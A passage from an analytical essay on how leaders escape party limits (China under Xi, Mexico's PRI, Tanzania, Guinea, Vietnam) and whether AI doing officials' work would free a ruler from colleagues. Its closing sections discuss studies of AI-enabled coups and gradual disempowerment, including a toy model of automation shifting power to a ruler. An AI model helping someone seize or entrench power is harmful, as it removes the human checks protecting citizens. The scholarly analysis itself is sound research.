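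### Were the Chinese rules ever binding?

Nathan made the best-known case that leadership politics in China had become institutionalized, meaning that formal and informal rules constrained what people did. He had expected the regime to fall after 1989, and this was part of his explanation for why it survived. He called the 2002 handover the most orderly in modern China's history outside democratic Taiwan. Jiang had served his full time and had not chosen his successor. The retired elders had not intervened, and senior officers who wanted Jiang to keep his military post had no influence on the outcome. No leader could force a nominee on the others, and Jiang failed to get his own choice as premier.

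Many scholars came to similar conclusions. Before Xi took over, Svolik wrote that people would expect him to serve no more than two five-year terms and to answer to the party's institutions. But Nathan had originally argued that the rules were reinforcing themselves partly because the factions were evenly balanced, so nobody had enough power to overturn them. He also said it was uncertain whether later successions would follow the same pattern.

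Fewsmith argues that the rules were never full institutions, which he thinks would require widely accepted rules for choosing leaders that are hard to change. He attributes the orderly appearance of the Jiang and Hu years to an uneven balance of power, the weakness of both men and the authority that Deng's choice of Hu still carried. He also thinks that a party built to mobilize people for tasks, such as fighting corruption or cleaning up pollution, needs a leader with loyal subordinates in key posts. Each general secretary therefore tried to fill those posts with his own people, and the rules did not hold when they prevented this.

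They also disagree about Bo Xilai, the party secretary of Chongqing, who campaigned for higher office after the party had passed him over in favor of Xi in 2007. Nathan says Bo merely stretched the norms, and that his career ended because of his wife's part in a murder. Fewsmith believes Bo conspired with the Standing Committee member in charge of security, and calls the affair a failed coup. If Fewsmith is right, some very senior people still considered the succession unsettled after the party had announced an heir. But his evidence consists largely of Xi's accusations against the losers, and he admits the details are unknown.

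In his debate with Fewsmith, published after the 2018 amendment, Nathan still held that China's system was institutionalized, since politicians fought for power through existing party bodies and even Xi had changed the constitution by the correct procedure. But he now agreed with Fewsmith that collective leadership had never been an institution. It existed because Deng, Jiang and Hu each had to deal with other powerful people, and many in the party disliked it because it made difficult decisions harder to reach.

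Much of their remaining disagreement comes from expecting different things of a strong party. Nathan's examples show a party that trains, promotes and retires its officials in an orderly way, which makes it a better instrument. Fewsmith is mostly asking whether the party could limit its leader. The best evidence of that would be a leader who wanted to stay, was strong enough to stay, and left because of a rule. Jiang in 2002 comes closest, but he left only one of his posts and kept control of much else. Hu stepped down fully in 2012, but he had never been strong enough for his departure to be much of a test.

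The rules may still have had some effect. A leader in Jiang's position, with rivals of roughly equal strength, would have found it hard to go back on a promise that the whole leadership knew about. Shih's point that people can make a rule credible by following it repeatedly also applies, though by 2012 the Politburo's age custom had been through only four congresses and the complete handover had happened only once. Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* overstates the constraint when it describes China's constitution as an authority above both the leader and the party, since a secret resolution in 1987 was enough to put three old men above the Politburo.

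### Mexico's single six-year term

*Authoritarian Institutions* (Egorov and Sonin, 2024) groups China's Communist Party from 1976 to 2019 with Mexico's PRI as ruling parties that coped with the succession problem by regularly rotating their top leaders. Mexico is a much better example, because none of China's first three party leaders after Mao left on schedule.

Boix and Svolik count more than 50 Mexican presidents in the four decades after independence in 1821, or about one every nine months. Porfirio Díaz then dominated the country from 1876 until a revolution ended his rule in 1911. The generals who had won the revolution kept fighting each other over the presidency. One of them, Álvaro Obregón, put down a revolt by half the army in 1923 over his choice of successor, Plutarco Elías Calles. Obregón later ran for a second term and was assassinated.

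Obregón's death left no general strong enough to take over alone. Calles called for Mexico to stop being a "one-man country," barred the top generals from running for president, and in 1929 founded the party that became the PRI. About a quarter of the army rebelled and was defeated in what was the last such revolt in Mexico.

Under the rules that followed, a Mexican president served one six-year term and could never run again, but he could choose his successor. This gave him a reason to leave quietly, since a successor who owed him the job was less likely to turn on him. The term limit also gave ambitious politicians a reason to wait, since the presidency would fall vacant again within six years, whereas in China Hu Jintao waited ten years as heir. A president who tried to stay would have threatened the plans of everyone who hoped to succeed him or to work for his successor.

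Boix and Svolik say that the choice of successor had to suit the party's officials, the labor unions and politicians in the legislature and the states. Presidents therefore could not build a following that kept growing from one term to the next. Calles was the main exception, because he kept trying to control the presidents who came after him. In 1936 one of them, Lázaro Cárdenas, had him put on a plane to the United States, which is far more than Jiang's successor ever did against Jiang.

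The PRI followed these rules until it lost the presidency in 2000. The rules limited how long a president ruled much more than what he could do in office. A term rule can therefore work without collective leadership. In China under Hu Jintao, the leader had to share power as well as give it up on time, but both limits depended on other people being strong enough to insist on them.

Mexico's rule also had fewer gaps than China's. It applied to the country's most powerful office, left no second post from which a former president could command the army, and had no exceptions for age or special circumstances, so a breach was much easier to see. But Mexico's leaders were also fairly evenly matched in 1929, and it is hard to say how much of the later stability came from that balance rather than the rule.

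### Tanzania and Guinea

In the 1970s, Tanzania and Guinea had very similar formal political systems. Each had a founding president, a single legal party, a legislature that met regularly and elections held on schedule. Meng compares them to show that these institutions did not determine whether the regime outlived its founder.

Guinea's constitution set no term limit for President Ahmed Sékou Touré, explicitly allowed him to run again, and laid out no clear succession procedure. For more than half his time in office he had no prime minister or defense minister. He replaced the defense ministers he did appoint after less than three years on average. He died in 1984 after being flown to Cleveland, Ohio, for emergency heart surgery. The army seized power before his colleagues could settle on a successor, and immediately disbanded the party, dissolved the legislature and abolished the constitution.

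Tanzania adopted both a term limit and a succession procedure under its first president, Julius Nyerere. Article 40 of the constitution limits a president to two terms, and under Article 37 the vice president takes over if the president dies or can no longer serve. Tanzanian presidents also kept the main cabinet posts filled and seldom changed their vice presidents. Nyerere retired in 1985, and his chosen successor, Ali Hassan Mwinyi, took over without trouble.

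Stable appointments gave people other than the leader the access to the state that Meng considers essential. A vice president who stays in the post for years can build up his own supporters. He is also an obvious replacement, so people who turn against the president don't have to agree on one before they can act. Touré prevented both by leaving posts empty and moving ministers around. The need for access to the state also helps explain why Hu Jintao gained so little from China's rules at first. They gave him the title on time, but Jiang's people held many of the posts he needed to exercise power.

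Two countries can't prove the argument. Nyerere may have accepted limits because he was willing to retire anyway, or because his party was already strong. Either could explain the peaceful handover even if the constitution mattered little. He had led the country since independence, and the two-term limit never forced him out. He also remained chairman of the party until 1990. Founders seem to find it easier to make rules for their successors than for themselves, and this was also true of Deng and Jiang.

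Mwinyi and the two presidents after him, none of whom wrote the limit, each left after two terms. In March 2021 President John Magufuli died in office, as Touré had, and Vice President Samia Suluhu Hassan was sworn in two days after his death was announced.

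## How the limits gave way under Xi Jinping

Xi Jinping started from a stronger position than Hu Jintao had. In November 2012 he took over the party and the Central Military Commission on the same day, whereas Hu had waited almost two years to take over the commission. But allies of Jiang Zemin still sat on the Standing Committee and held senior posts in the army and the police. The age custom also required Xi to give up the party leadership in 2022, when he would be 69, and the constitution as it then stood required him to leave the presidency the following March, but he kept both posts.

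### Removing the people who could enforce the limits

Xi left the rules alone for his first five years and concentrated on personnel. His anti-corruption campaign relied on the party's discipline inspectors, who can detain a member and end his career without going to court. Local inspectors had answered mainly to the party secretary of their own province or city, who could quietly stop a case. From 2013 the party made them answer mainly to the inspectors one level above. Discipline inspectors have since investigated millions of people to varying degrees and brought down hundreds of senior officials and generals, according to The Straits Times' *Tougher discipline, and Xi's authority, key at China's Communist Party's fifth plenum* (2026).

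Nearly all of these people were too junior to threaten Xi, but a few had belonged to the small group that could have held him to the limits. Zhou Yongkang had overseen the police and the courts from the Standing Committee until 2012. By custom the party did not prosecute anyone who had sat on that committee, but a court jailed Zhou for life in 2015. The party also expelled Xu Caihou and Guo Boxiong, the two vice chairmen through whom Jiang had kept his hold on the army under Hu. Ling Jihua, who had run Hu's office, received a life sentence in 2016. Sun Zhengcai, one of the two youngest members of the Politburo and a possible successor to Xi, was purged in 2017.

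These men came from different networks, so no single group had a reason to defend them all. Geddes and colleagues describe the same weakness in coalitions of factions, where the leader can deal with one faction at a time. Many of the charges may well have been true, but corruption was so common that inspectors could probably have built a case against a great many senior officials. It therefore mattered a great deal who chose the cases.

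Xi also gained more direct control of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that deals with unrest. Until January 2018, it took orders from the cabinet and provincial governments as well as from the military commission, which Xi chairs. Since then, it has answered only to the commission.

### New commissions under Xi's chairmanship

In late 2013 the party set up a National Security Commission and a "leading group" to direct reform across the government. It added another leading group for internet policy in early 2014. Xi chaired all three, as well as the group for economic policy, which premiers had largely managed until then. In 2018 the party turned several of these groups into permanent commissions.

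Xi's commissions took business away from both the cabinet and the Standing Committee. Slater called this kind of move "circumventing" when Mahathir made it. The premier and other Standing Committee members also sat on the commissions, but usually as Xi's deputies, so people who were roughly his equals on the Standing Committee became his subordinates.

The party soon made this ranking explicit. In October 2016 the Central Committee named Xi its "core," a title that Hu had never received. A year later the Politburo agreed that each member would report in writing on their work every year to the Central Committee and to Xi as general secretary, which made him more like their boss than the chairman of their committee.

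In Boix and Svolik's model, allies become alarmed when a ruler starts making decisions outside the committee. Xi's colleagues had several such warnings by the end of 2017, most of which the party had announced publicly. No reliable account has emerged of any of them trying to organize a response.

### The end of the presidential term limit

On March 11, 2018, China's legislature, the National People's Congress, passed a set of constitutional amendments that deleted the clause limiting the president to two consecutive terms. The vote was 2,958 to 2, with 3 abstentions and 1 invalid ballot. The Central Committee had approved the amendments in January, but its public statement did not mention terms of office. The public learned of that change on February 25, two weeks before the vote.

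Official commentaries argued that the presidency should match the posts of general secretary and military chairman, which had no term limits. The party could also have made the three posts match by limiting the other two.

The timing of the 2018 vote probably mattered as much as the vote itself. The old limit would not have forced Xi out of the presidency until March 2023. If he had waited until then, he would have been asking for an exception for himself while his colleagues were already discussing his successor. In 2018 there was no upcoming vacancy and no obvious successor. Xi had joined the Standing Committee at 54, five years before he became leader, but the 2017 party congress put nobody on the committee who was young enough to follow the same path. By 2022 there was no longer a fixed date around which his opponents might have organized.

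The age custom broke down next. In October 2022 Xi began a third term as general secretary at 69, a year past the cutoff, and General Zhang Youxia stayed on the Politburo at 72. Premier Li Keqiang and another Standing Committee member, Wang Yang, left the leadership at 67, although the custom would have let both stay. The custom therefore no longer determined who stayed and who left. Xi's associates filled the new Standing Committee, and in March 2023 the legislature gave him a third term as president by 2,952 votes to none.

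### The plenum of October 2026

On paper, the Central Committee elects the general secretary and could replace him. The current committee held its fifth plenum from October 26 to 29, 2026. According to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), 162 full members attended, about a fifth fewer than the 205 elected at the 2022 congress. *The Fifth Plenum* (Hu, 2026), an article in the magazine Bitter Winter, cites a finding by the newsletter writer Bill Bishop that no plenum with published figures had drawn so few since 1968, during the Cultural Revolution.

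Purges explain much of the shortfall but not all of it. The party has removed 37 of the full members elected in 2022, according to IANS's *Empty seats at China's plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026), which draws on an analysis in The Diplomat. Alternates have taken over some of those seats. Nearly 20 other full members were absent from the plenum, and the party had announced investigations of only three of them. Some of the rest may have been ill.

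The plenum confirmed the expulsion of 33 people from the party, 16 of them military officers. Zhang Youxia was the most prominent. He had been the senior vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and observers had once regarded him as the general Xi trusted most. His case shows how little the Central Committee had to decide:

- On August 28 he lost his seat on the state's military commission, the government counterpart of the party's commission, as AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported.
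- On September 21 the Politburo expelled him and General Liu Zhenli from the party after approving reports from the military commission, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026).
- At the end of October the Central Committee confirmed what the Politburo had already done, according to Xinhua's *CPC plenum concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance* (2026).

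The party's constitution requires a two-thirds vote of the Central Committee to expel one of the committee's members, but it allows the Politburo to act first and seek confirmation later. By the time the committee met, Zhang had been out of the party for five weeks. In *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (Loo, 2026), Chen Gang, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, says the number of expulsions the meeting approved shows that the party as a whole endorses Xi's campaign. This seems too strong, because anyone who voted against the expulsions would have been defending people the leadership had already condemned, some of them for disloyalty. The vote is therefore weak evidence of what members thought.

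Only Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, who rose as head of the army's discipline inspectors, remain active on the seven-seat military commission. The plenum elected Zhang to the Politburo. Few Chinese officers now have the rank or standing to sway a leadership struggle as Zhukov did in Moscow in 1957.

Three of the 24 Politburo members elected in 2022 had gone, the most in one term since 1980, Jean Christopher Mittelstaedt of the University of Zurich told Reuters (carried by The Straits Times). Most of the people purged since 2022 had risen under Xi, so he was no longer clearing out his predecessors' men. He may be strong enough to do without former allies, or he may have discovered real opposition. The official charges don't show which is true, because his own subordinates wrote them. But he removed the army's most senior general without any visible resistance, whereas Hu Jintao never managed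 to replace Jiang's two vice chairmen.

These purges could also endanger Xi, since Khrushchev's colleagues moved against him once they feared for their own posts. Chinese officials probably have more reason to want Xi gone than they did in 2018, but fewer of them could lead an attempt to remove him. Analysts widely expect him to win a fourth term at the next party congress, in the second half of 2027.

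### Why his colleagues did not stop him

Fewsmith's view that the rules never really bound anyone fits much of the evidence. The written limit covered only the presidency, the weakest of the three posts, and the age custom had forced out only leaders too weak to resist it. But the term limit must have inconvenienced Xi, or he would not have needed to abolish it. He could have handed the presidency to an ally in 2023 and kept leading the party and the army, as Deng had exercised power without ever being president. He may have worried that a second man with the title of head of state would give opponents someone to rally around.

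Another explanation is that senior officials believed the party was in crisis and wanted a strong leader. The communique of October 2026 describes the situation before Xi as "grave," with "weak, hollow, and watered-down Party leadership." The winners wrote this account, so it is poor evidence of what their colleagues believed in 2012. The decisions of that year are better evidence. Before Xi controlled the party, its outgoing leaders and elders cut the Standing Committee from nine members to seven and immediately gave him command of the army. They had just been through the Bo Xilai affair, and Nathan notes that collective leadership was unpopular with many in the party.

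If Xi's colleagues did want a stronger leader, they agreed to his first steps, so those steps didn't overcome any restraint. They may have thought they could stop him later. A sense of crisis explains the third and fourth terms less well, since the same communique claims that Xi's campaign has dealt with the party's lax discipline "at the root."

Kaire's argument about free riding could explain why nobody acted once the danger was obvious. Any Politburo member who confronted Xi risked ending up like Zhou Yongkang, so each had a reason to leave it to the others. The public record fits several other explanations as well as it fits this one. Some members may have agreed with Xi, some may have been afraid to sound out colleagues, and some had taken the seats of people he purged. No minutes or memoirs like the Soviet ones are available for China since 2012, so free riding remains plausible but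 untested there.

### What happens when retired leaders fade

The last explanation concerns former leaders. The political scientists Junyan Jiang, Tianyang Xi and Haojun Xie tested whether retired leaders usually restrain their successors, as Jiang Zemin had restrained Hu Jintao. They studied 127 autocratic regimes in 101 countries from 1950 to 2019, leaving out each regime's founder, who had no predecessor.

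One measure of a leader's power uses counts of books and other publications to avoid relying on experts' impressions. It is the logarithm of a yearly ratio, in which the number of publications that mention the leader is divided by the number that mention the country's most prominent other politician. On average, the leader appeared about three times as often as that politician. The comparison excludes former leaders because a predecessor's death would otherwise automatically raise the successor's score.

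The researchers compared each leader only with himself, before and after the death of his most influential predecessor, so his personality, the way he took office and the regime he inherited stayed the same. Comparing different countries would be misleading, because a party with strong rules tends to have both living ex-leaders and a restrained current leader, even if the ex-leaders do nothing to restrain him. A departing leader may also pick a weak successor on purpose. Most of the deaths were natural, so their timing probably had little to do with how powerful the successor was becoming.

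The researchers found that having a living predecessor from the same regime lowered a leader's power by about 0.17 standard deviations in the short run and about 0.24 in the long run. The long-run effect is larger because power carries over from one year to the next. The effect appeared only where the predecessor had left office more or less by consent. It seemed to arise because leaders with a living predecessor had less freedom to appoint and dismiss senior officials, though the researchers call this evidence suggestive.

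A retired leader can also bring together people who would not otherwise act. When President Miguel Alemán considered a second term in Mexico, Lázaro Cárdenas organized discontented members of the ruling party behind another candidate, and Alemán gave up the idea. Cárdenas had the standing to act first, which Xi's colleagues seem to have lacked.

The effect is modest, about a quarter of a typical difference between observations. Publications also measure fame, which is not quite the same as power, and the database's publications come mostly from American libraries. The result is still stronger evidence than a list of examples, because little else would explain why a leader's power rises just after an old man dies.

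This explanation fits Xi's case only in part. Jiang Zemin died on November 30, 2022, more than four years after the term limit was removed and five weeks after Xi began his third term, so Jiang's death can't explain either event. But Jiang was already 86 when Xi took over, and by 2015 the party had expelled Zhou, Xu and Guo. Hu Jintao had given up all his posts at once and had never built a network comparable to Jiang's. The researchers attribute Xi's rapid rise mainly to his predecessor's weakness.

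Xi also did much to weaken the retired leaders himself, so their decline was partly a cause of his growing power and partly a result of it. A healthy elder might have slowed him down, but only with allies in office, and Xi was removing them.

The order of events favors the explanation that leaders kept to the limits because they could be removed. Between 2013 and 2017, Xi moved against the people who could have enforced the limits, and the party changed the written rule only afterward, in 2018. That change was easy because the rules were weak, and a shared sense of crisis probably made his earlier moves acceptable.

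### Vietnam in 2026

Vietnam's Communist Party divided its top posts among different people for longer than China's did. Vietnamese call the general secretary, the state president, the prime minister and the chair of the National Assembly the "four pillars." Fulcrum's *To Lam's Consolidation of Power* describes the general secretary under this tradition as first among equals.

On April 7, 2026, Vietnam's National Assembly elected General Secretary To Lam as president by 495 votes to none, according to VNA's *Party General Secretary To Lam elected as State President for 2026–2031 term*. In recent decades, one person had held both posts only twice, in 2018 and in 2024, each time briefly and to fill a vacancy. The second time, it was To Lam. Nobody had held both from the start of a term since Vietnam began its economic reforms four decades ago, according to Nguyen (2026) in *Can Vietnam's powerful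 new leadership deliver its development goals?* To Lam also heads the party's military commission and the National Defense and Security Council, Thuy Dung (2026) reported on the government's news site.

Purges came first in Vietnam too. To Lam ran the Ministry of Public Security from 2016 to 2024. In his last two years there, an anti-corruption campaign forced out two presidents and a chair of the National Assembly, who had held two of the three top posts besides party general secretary.

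Asia Times argues that calling this the end of collective leadership may be an overstatement. In 2024 the party added a fifth pillar, the standing member of its Secretariat, so other people still hold three of the five posts. To Lam also lacks some of Xi's tools, according to DW's *Is Vietnam becoming more like China?* (2026). Vietnam's party rules, unlike China's, limit the general secretary to two consecutive terms, although To Lam's predecessor, Nguyen Phu Trong, won an exception in 2021. Vietnam has probably not gone as far as China, but the division of posts was its clearest safeguard. In November 2026 To Lam still held both offices and was calling for proposals to amend the constitution, according to Viet Nam News' *Top leader calls for strict enforcement of Constitution, preparation for comprehensive amendments* (2026).

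### A growing party without limits on its leader

Xi escaped his party's limits while human officials still ran the whole administration, so a ruler can evidently do this without AI doing officials' work. When the legislature abolished the term limit in 2018, no AI system could have run a county office. Xi's third term began about five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The discipline inspectors used databases, but people chose the targets, questioned them and wrote the reports.

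The party grew as its hold on Xi weakened, from about 85 million members at the end of 2012 to more than 101 million at the end of 2025. The new commissions gave it more direct control over the ministries, and its inspectors could reach officials whom local party secretaries had once protected. Although the rules that applied to Xi have disappeared, everyone below him faces stricter ones. In an article published just before the plenum, he called for putting the power of officials in "an institutional cage."

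However, the party still carries out Xi's orders imperfectly. Anthony Saich, a China scholar at Harvard, told Loo that Xi may control the political center but remains frustrated with local officials, who often pretend to comply or do as little as possible. Mittelstaedt added that officials can now be punished both for mistakes and for doing nothing, so they focus on work that looks good on paper. They document everything and report the numbers their superiors want, and punishing them for this tends to make them do it more.

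Xi therefore seems to fall between the two thresholds in Boix and Svolik's model, where a ruler still needs other people but they can no longer replace him. His officials can passively resist him in thousands of small ways without threatening his post. AI that did their work could end much of this resistance, but officials had largely lost the power to remove him before such AI existed.

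## Whether officials' hold over a ruler comes from their work, their votes or force

Officials can frustrate a ruler by working slowly, but Khrushchev's colleagues removed him by other means. Whether AI would free a ruler from his party therefore depends on whether officials restrain him through their work, their votes or their command of armed men.

### The case that AI ends a ruler's dependence on people

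*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, makes this case most directly. They start from the observation that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order or tell somebody about it. They argue that AI that obeyed one person could take over all these jobs, and the ruler could then do without even the close allies who had helped him into power.

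This requires AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as public administration, strategic planning and weapons design. It must also do physical work through robots, including soldiers' work. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this was far beyond any system available when they wrote. They write mainly about how somebody could seize power, in a democracy or a dictatorship, and automated armies worry them most.

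A ruler with an automated army would have little to fear from his officials, whatever had restrained him before. This is much harder to show for a ruler who has automated his offices but still relies on human soldiers, which is the situation in an AI-run administration, at least at first.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that states serve human interests partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff the army and police, and make and apply the law. This includes autocracies, whose security forces are made up of people who can refuse orders or stand aside while somebody else overthrows the government. As AI replaces these people, the state has less reason to care what they want.

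Kulveit and colleagues assume no sudden jump in what AI can do. Governments would adopt it step by step, because it is cheaper than officials and because rival states are adopting it too. But by the end, machines would outcompete people in almost every role, so their full conclusion requires AI almost as capable as Forethought's does.

They are also less sure that the ruler would benefit. Politicians might rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. They would nominally make the decisions but have little influence over them. A ruler who no longer depended on officials might therefore depend instead on systems he could not understand or check.

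Some of the historical evidence for this kind of argument is about rulers who became less dependent on taxpayers but still depended on their generals. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state run by AI with one funded by oil, whose government needs little tax from its citizens and so has less reason to listen to them. But they also point out that such governments spend oil money to keep the loyalty of powerful families and the army.

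*Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arose and lasted, has the same problem. Von Knebel argues that elites gave ordinary people the vote partly because they needed large armies and educated workers, and that automation would reduce the value of both. This may well be right, but it concerns the bargaining power of millions of people over decades, whereas a Politburo has about two dozen members, who might be able to remove a leader in an afternoon.

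### What officials can withhold

An official can withhold his work by refusing an order, carrying it out slowly, or falsely reporting that he has done it. This limits what a ruler can achieve, and automating offices would directly weaken that limit. But withholding work may not shorten a ruler's time in power, because he can usually find somebody else to do the job. Communist parties keep lists of reserve candidates for this purpose.

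The Soviet Politburo under Lenin and Stalin shows how little an important job could protect an official. Politburo members held all the top posts in the government, so the state depended on them as much as on anybody, but Stalin could find other people to run the ministries. Egorov and Sonin count 40 people who joined the Politburo between 1919 and 1952, including 12 without a vote. By the end of 1952, 28 of the 40 were dead, and the Politburo itself had decided to execute 17 of them. Only one man left the Politburo during those years and survived.

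Officials would have more power if they all stopped work at once, since no list of reserves is long enough to replace everyone. AI could take this power away too. But a joint refusal requires as much secret agreement as a plot and gives the ruler more time to respond. Neither side in Moscow seems to have threatened one in 1957 or 1964, so AI would be taking away a power that officials have apparently seldom used against their leader.

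Automating officials' work does not change who has a vote. A minister on the Central Committee has the same vote whether his ministry employs 10,000 people or runs on a few racks of computers. If the committee has the right to dismiss the leader, it keeps that right until somebody changes the rules.

Command of armed men doesn't depend directly on office work either. Svolik argues that political influence in a dictatorship must be backed by a credible threat of violence, and the threat need not be large. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Using AI to handle a defense ministry's payroll and supply orders would not by itself determine whom those battalions obeyed, although automating weapons and policing might.

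Votes and force decided the struggles of 1957 and 1964, which is a serious objection to the most common form of the premise. The losers in 1957 ran much of the government's daily work but lost anyway. A ruler could presumably automate every office in the country and still lose his post to colleagues who had the votes and the security chief's support.

### Whether people who run nothing can remove a ruler

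The best reply to this objection is that officials' votes and force depend partly on their work. A provincial party secretary sits on the Central Committee because he runs a province. He decides who gets promoted and where money goes, so thousands of people have a reason to stay on good terms with him. Colleagues want his support because he can do things for them in return.

Boix and Svolik include something like this in their account of power-sharing. The allies in their model want a share of the benefits of government partly to pay their own followers and keep their influence at home. Khrushchev won over regional leaders in a similar way, by giving them more control of budgets and staff.

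If AI allocated the province's budget and chose its officials, the secretary would keep his title and his vote, but nobody in the province would owe him anything, and he would have nothing to offer a colleague thinking of joining him. If he and others like him voted to dismiss the ruler, the ruler might ignore them. A general deciding whom to obey would be choosing between a committee with no followers and a working government. The ruler could also leave such secretaries off the next Central Committee without risking trouble in their provinces.

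In the 1980s, China's party elders forced out two general secretaries, even though some of the elders no longer held any office. This is some evidence that people who no longer run anything can remove a leader. But the elders' influence came from their earlier work. They had commanded armies and built ministries, and many serving officers and officials still deferred to them. Deng also still chaired the military commission.

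Automation would therefore probably weaken a ruling committee slowly. Its first members would still have old friends in the army and subordinates who owed them their careers. Members who joined twenty years later, and who had never run anything, would have far fewer such allies. The reply is convincing about that later committee but not about the first years of an AI-run administration, when a ruler who felt safe because AI ran his offices could be badly mistaken.

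Even the later committee might have some power. Soldiers may obey a committee because each expects the others to, and under Myerson's theory of shared expectations, this could continue after the members had lost their ministries. But a ruler would have less to fear from testing the soldiers' obedience, since the committee would have no other means of resisting him.

### Adding automation to the power-sharing model

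Boix and Svolik's model can show how much depends on the answer. In the example used earlier, governing takes 0.55 of all the power in the country and the ruler has 0.30, which leaves 0.70 for everybody else. Suppose that a fraction *w* of that 0.70 rests on office work, and that AI takes over a fraction *a* of the work. If the power that came from this work passes to the ruler, his new share is:

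λ = 0.30 + 0.70 × *w* × *a*

The ruler's colleagues can no longer remove him once λ passes 0.45, and he no longer needs them once it reaches 0.55. The table shows how much office work AI would have to take over before λ crossed each threshold.

| Share of other people's power that rests on office work (*w*) | Automation needed before they can't remove him | Automation needed before he can do without them | His share of power after full automation |
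|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 71% | 0.65 |
| 30% | 71% | Never reached | 0.51 |
| 20% | Never reached | Never reached | 0.44 |

These figures are all invented for illustration, and nobody has measured how much of a Politburo's power rests on office work. But the order of the thresholds does not depend on the figures, as long as governing requires more than half of all power.

If half of other people's power rests on office work, the ruler becomes safe before AI has taken over half of that work. If 30 percent does, he becomes safe when AI has taken over 71 percent of it, though he still needs some allies even if AI does all of it. If 20 percent does, he is not quite safe even when AI does all of it, because his allies could still bring him down, but 91 percent of them would have to defect, compared with 40 percent before automation.

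The calculation assumes that the power officials lose goes to the ruler personally. If the AI would instead serve anyone who took over his office, it would make the country easier to govern for a challenger as well as for him. In the model, this lowers the share of power needed to govern and leaves the ruler's own share at 0.30. If the share needed fell from 0.55 to 0.51, only about 10 percent of his allies would have to defect to remove him. Such AI could therefore make a ruler considerably less secure.

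A more basic weakness, which the events of 1957 exposed, is that the model adds all kinds of power together. If removing a leader takes both votes and troops, and automation affects neither, the ruler may gain a lot of power in the model without becoming any safer. The table is more useful if officials' votes and influence over soldiers do depend on the offices they run, as the reply to the objection suggests.

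Colleagues who understood all this would have good reason to act while they still could. Boix and Svolik predict frequent changes of leader when a ruler has become strong enough to break his bargains but not strong enough to be safe. He breaks his promises year after year, and his allies put up with it only until a more attractive challenger appears. A period of partial automation might therefore be dangerous for a ruler.

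However, the change might be hard to recognize. A ruler who wanted AI in the tax offices could give two respectable reasons, efficiency and competition with other countries, which Kulveit and colleagues also discuss. A minister who objected would seem to be protecting his own job. Each step would have an innocent explanation, as with the garrison commander in Svolik's theory, and few people would risk a coup to stop one.

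### Why a ruler would want to replace his subordinates

A ruler who worries about his colleagues probably cares more about loyalty than efficiency. Egorov and Sonin argue that every dictator must choose between loyal subordinates and competent ones. He needs somebody to tell him which threats are real, such as a new opposition leader or a change in the public mood. A competent minister is better at this, but is also more likely to join the dictator's enemies when the dictator is vulnerable, which is when loyalty matters most. An insecure dictator may therefore prefer a loyal but mediocre minister.

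A made-up example shows why this can be rational. Suppose a competent minister recognizes 90 percent of serious plots but joins a quarter of those he recognizes. He protects the dictator from about 68 percent of plots. A loyal but less able minister recognizes only 70 percent but never joins any, so he protects the dictator from 70 percent and is the slightly safer choice. An AI system that recognized 90 percent of plots and never joined one would protect the dictator much better than either minister.

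The political scientist Scott Gehlbach credits Egorov and Sonin with the first model of this trade-off in autocracies. He is working with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja on a newer model in which the subordinate can also attempt a coup to replace the dictator. A ruler would not fear this from an AI he was sure he could control. Kulveit and colleagues list this among the reasons for states to adopt AI, since systems under effective control would not build their own power or oppose a leader out of conviction.

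Historical studies reviewed by Egorov and Sonin suggest that the trade-off between loyalty and competence is real. Bai and Zhou found that the Cultural Revolution replaced the most competent members of China's elite with mediocre people. Mattingly examined 12,000 appointments in the Chinese army and concluded that an autocratic regime promotes loyal officers over those with combat experience when its worries shift from foreign enemies to domestic ones.

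The trade-off can also get worse over time. In a 2023 paper, Egorov and Sonin argue that repression makes a dictator less likely to fall but gives him more to lose if he does. He therefore cares even more about loyalty, gets worse advice and makes worse decisions. If they are right, capable AI would most benefit rulers who have already driven away competent people.

AI could also weaken a ruling committee without replacing any of its members. At present, a leader who fills his Politburo with obedient mediocrities governs badly as a result. Victor Shih, whose review of Torigian's book defended the force of party rules, calls the officials Mao appointed in his last years a "coalition of the weak", and China's economy stagnated in that period. If AI did the work that requires ability, a ruler could choose his colleagues for their obedience alone and still have competent ministries. The members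 would keep their votes, but they would have little talent for organizing anything and no reputation of their own.

Automation seems more likely to affect votes in this way than through any formal change to the committee. It would not make a ruler completely safe. Khrushchev's own appointees helped vote him out, and even an untalented official may join a plot when he thinks he is about to lose his job.

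The trade-off matters most for the few people close enough to a ruler to betray him effectively. Automating every county office would make his government more obedient, but he would still need a security chief, who might betray him. A ruler who worried mainly about betrayal would want to automate the top jobs first, but those are also the jobs where a mistake by an AI system could do him the most harm.

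### Why a ruler might keep the party anyway

A well-run party can ease the trade-off between loyalty and competence without AI. Egorov and Sonin cite research by Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim, who found that China's party after Mao avoided having to choose between the two by rotating officials through different jobs and promoting them within the party. They also cite Shih, Adolph and Liu, who found that personal connections still mattered a great deal for promotion at the very top. The party's solution was incomplete, but it had fewer drawbacks for the ruler than a purge and did not require him to trust a new technology.

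Government jobs are also rewards. In the Soviet Union, cars were scarce and the state decided which officials got them. Egorov and Sonin describe archival research by Lazarev and Gregory, who concluded that the state gave cars to middle-ranking officials mainly to buy their loyalty. A ruler who abolishes a ministry's jobs saves the salaries but has fewer favors to hand out. He could instead keep the jobs and let AI do the work, leaving officials with titles and cars but nothing to do. The party would still distribute rewards, but its members would lose whatever hold over him their work had given them.

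Such rewards would win less loyalty if officials expected to lose them soon. Magaloni's *Credible power sharing and the longevity of authoritarian rule* argues that a dictator's promise to share power is believable only if the party really controls access to posts and people expect it to last. This helps the dictator because supporters with a secure future are less likely to join a conspiracy or a coup. An official lacks that security if his job exists only because the ruler has not yet abolished it.

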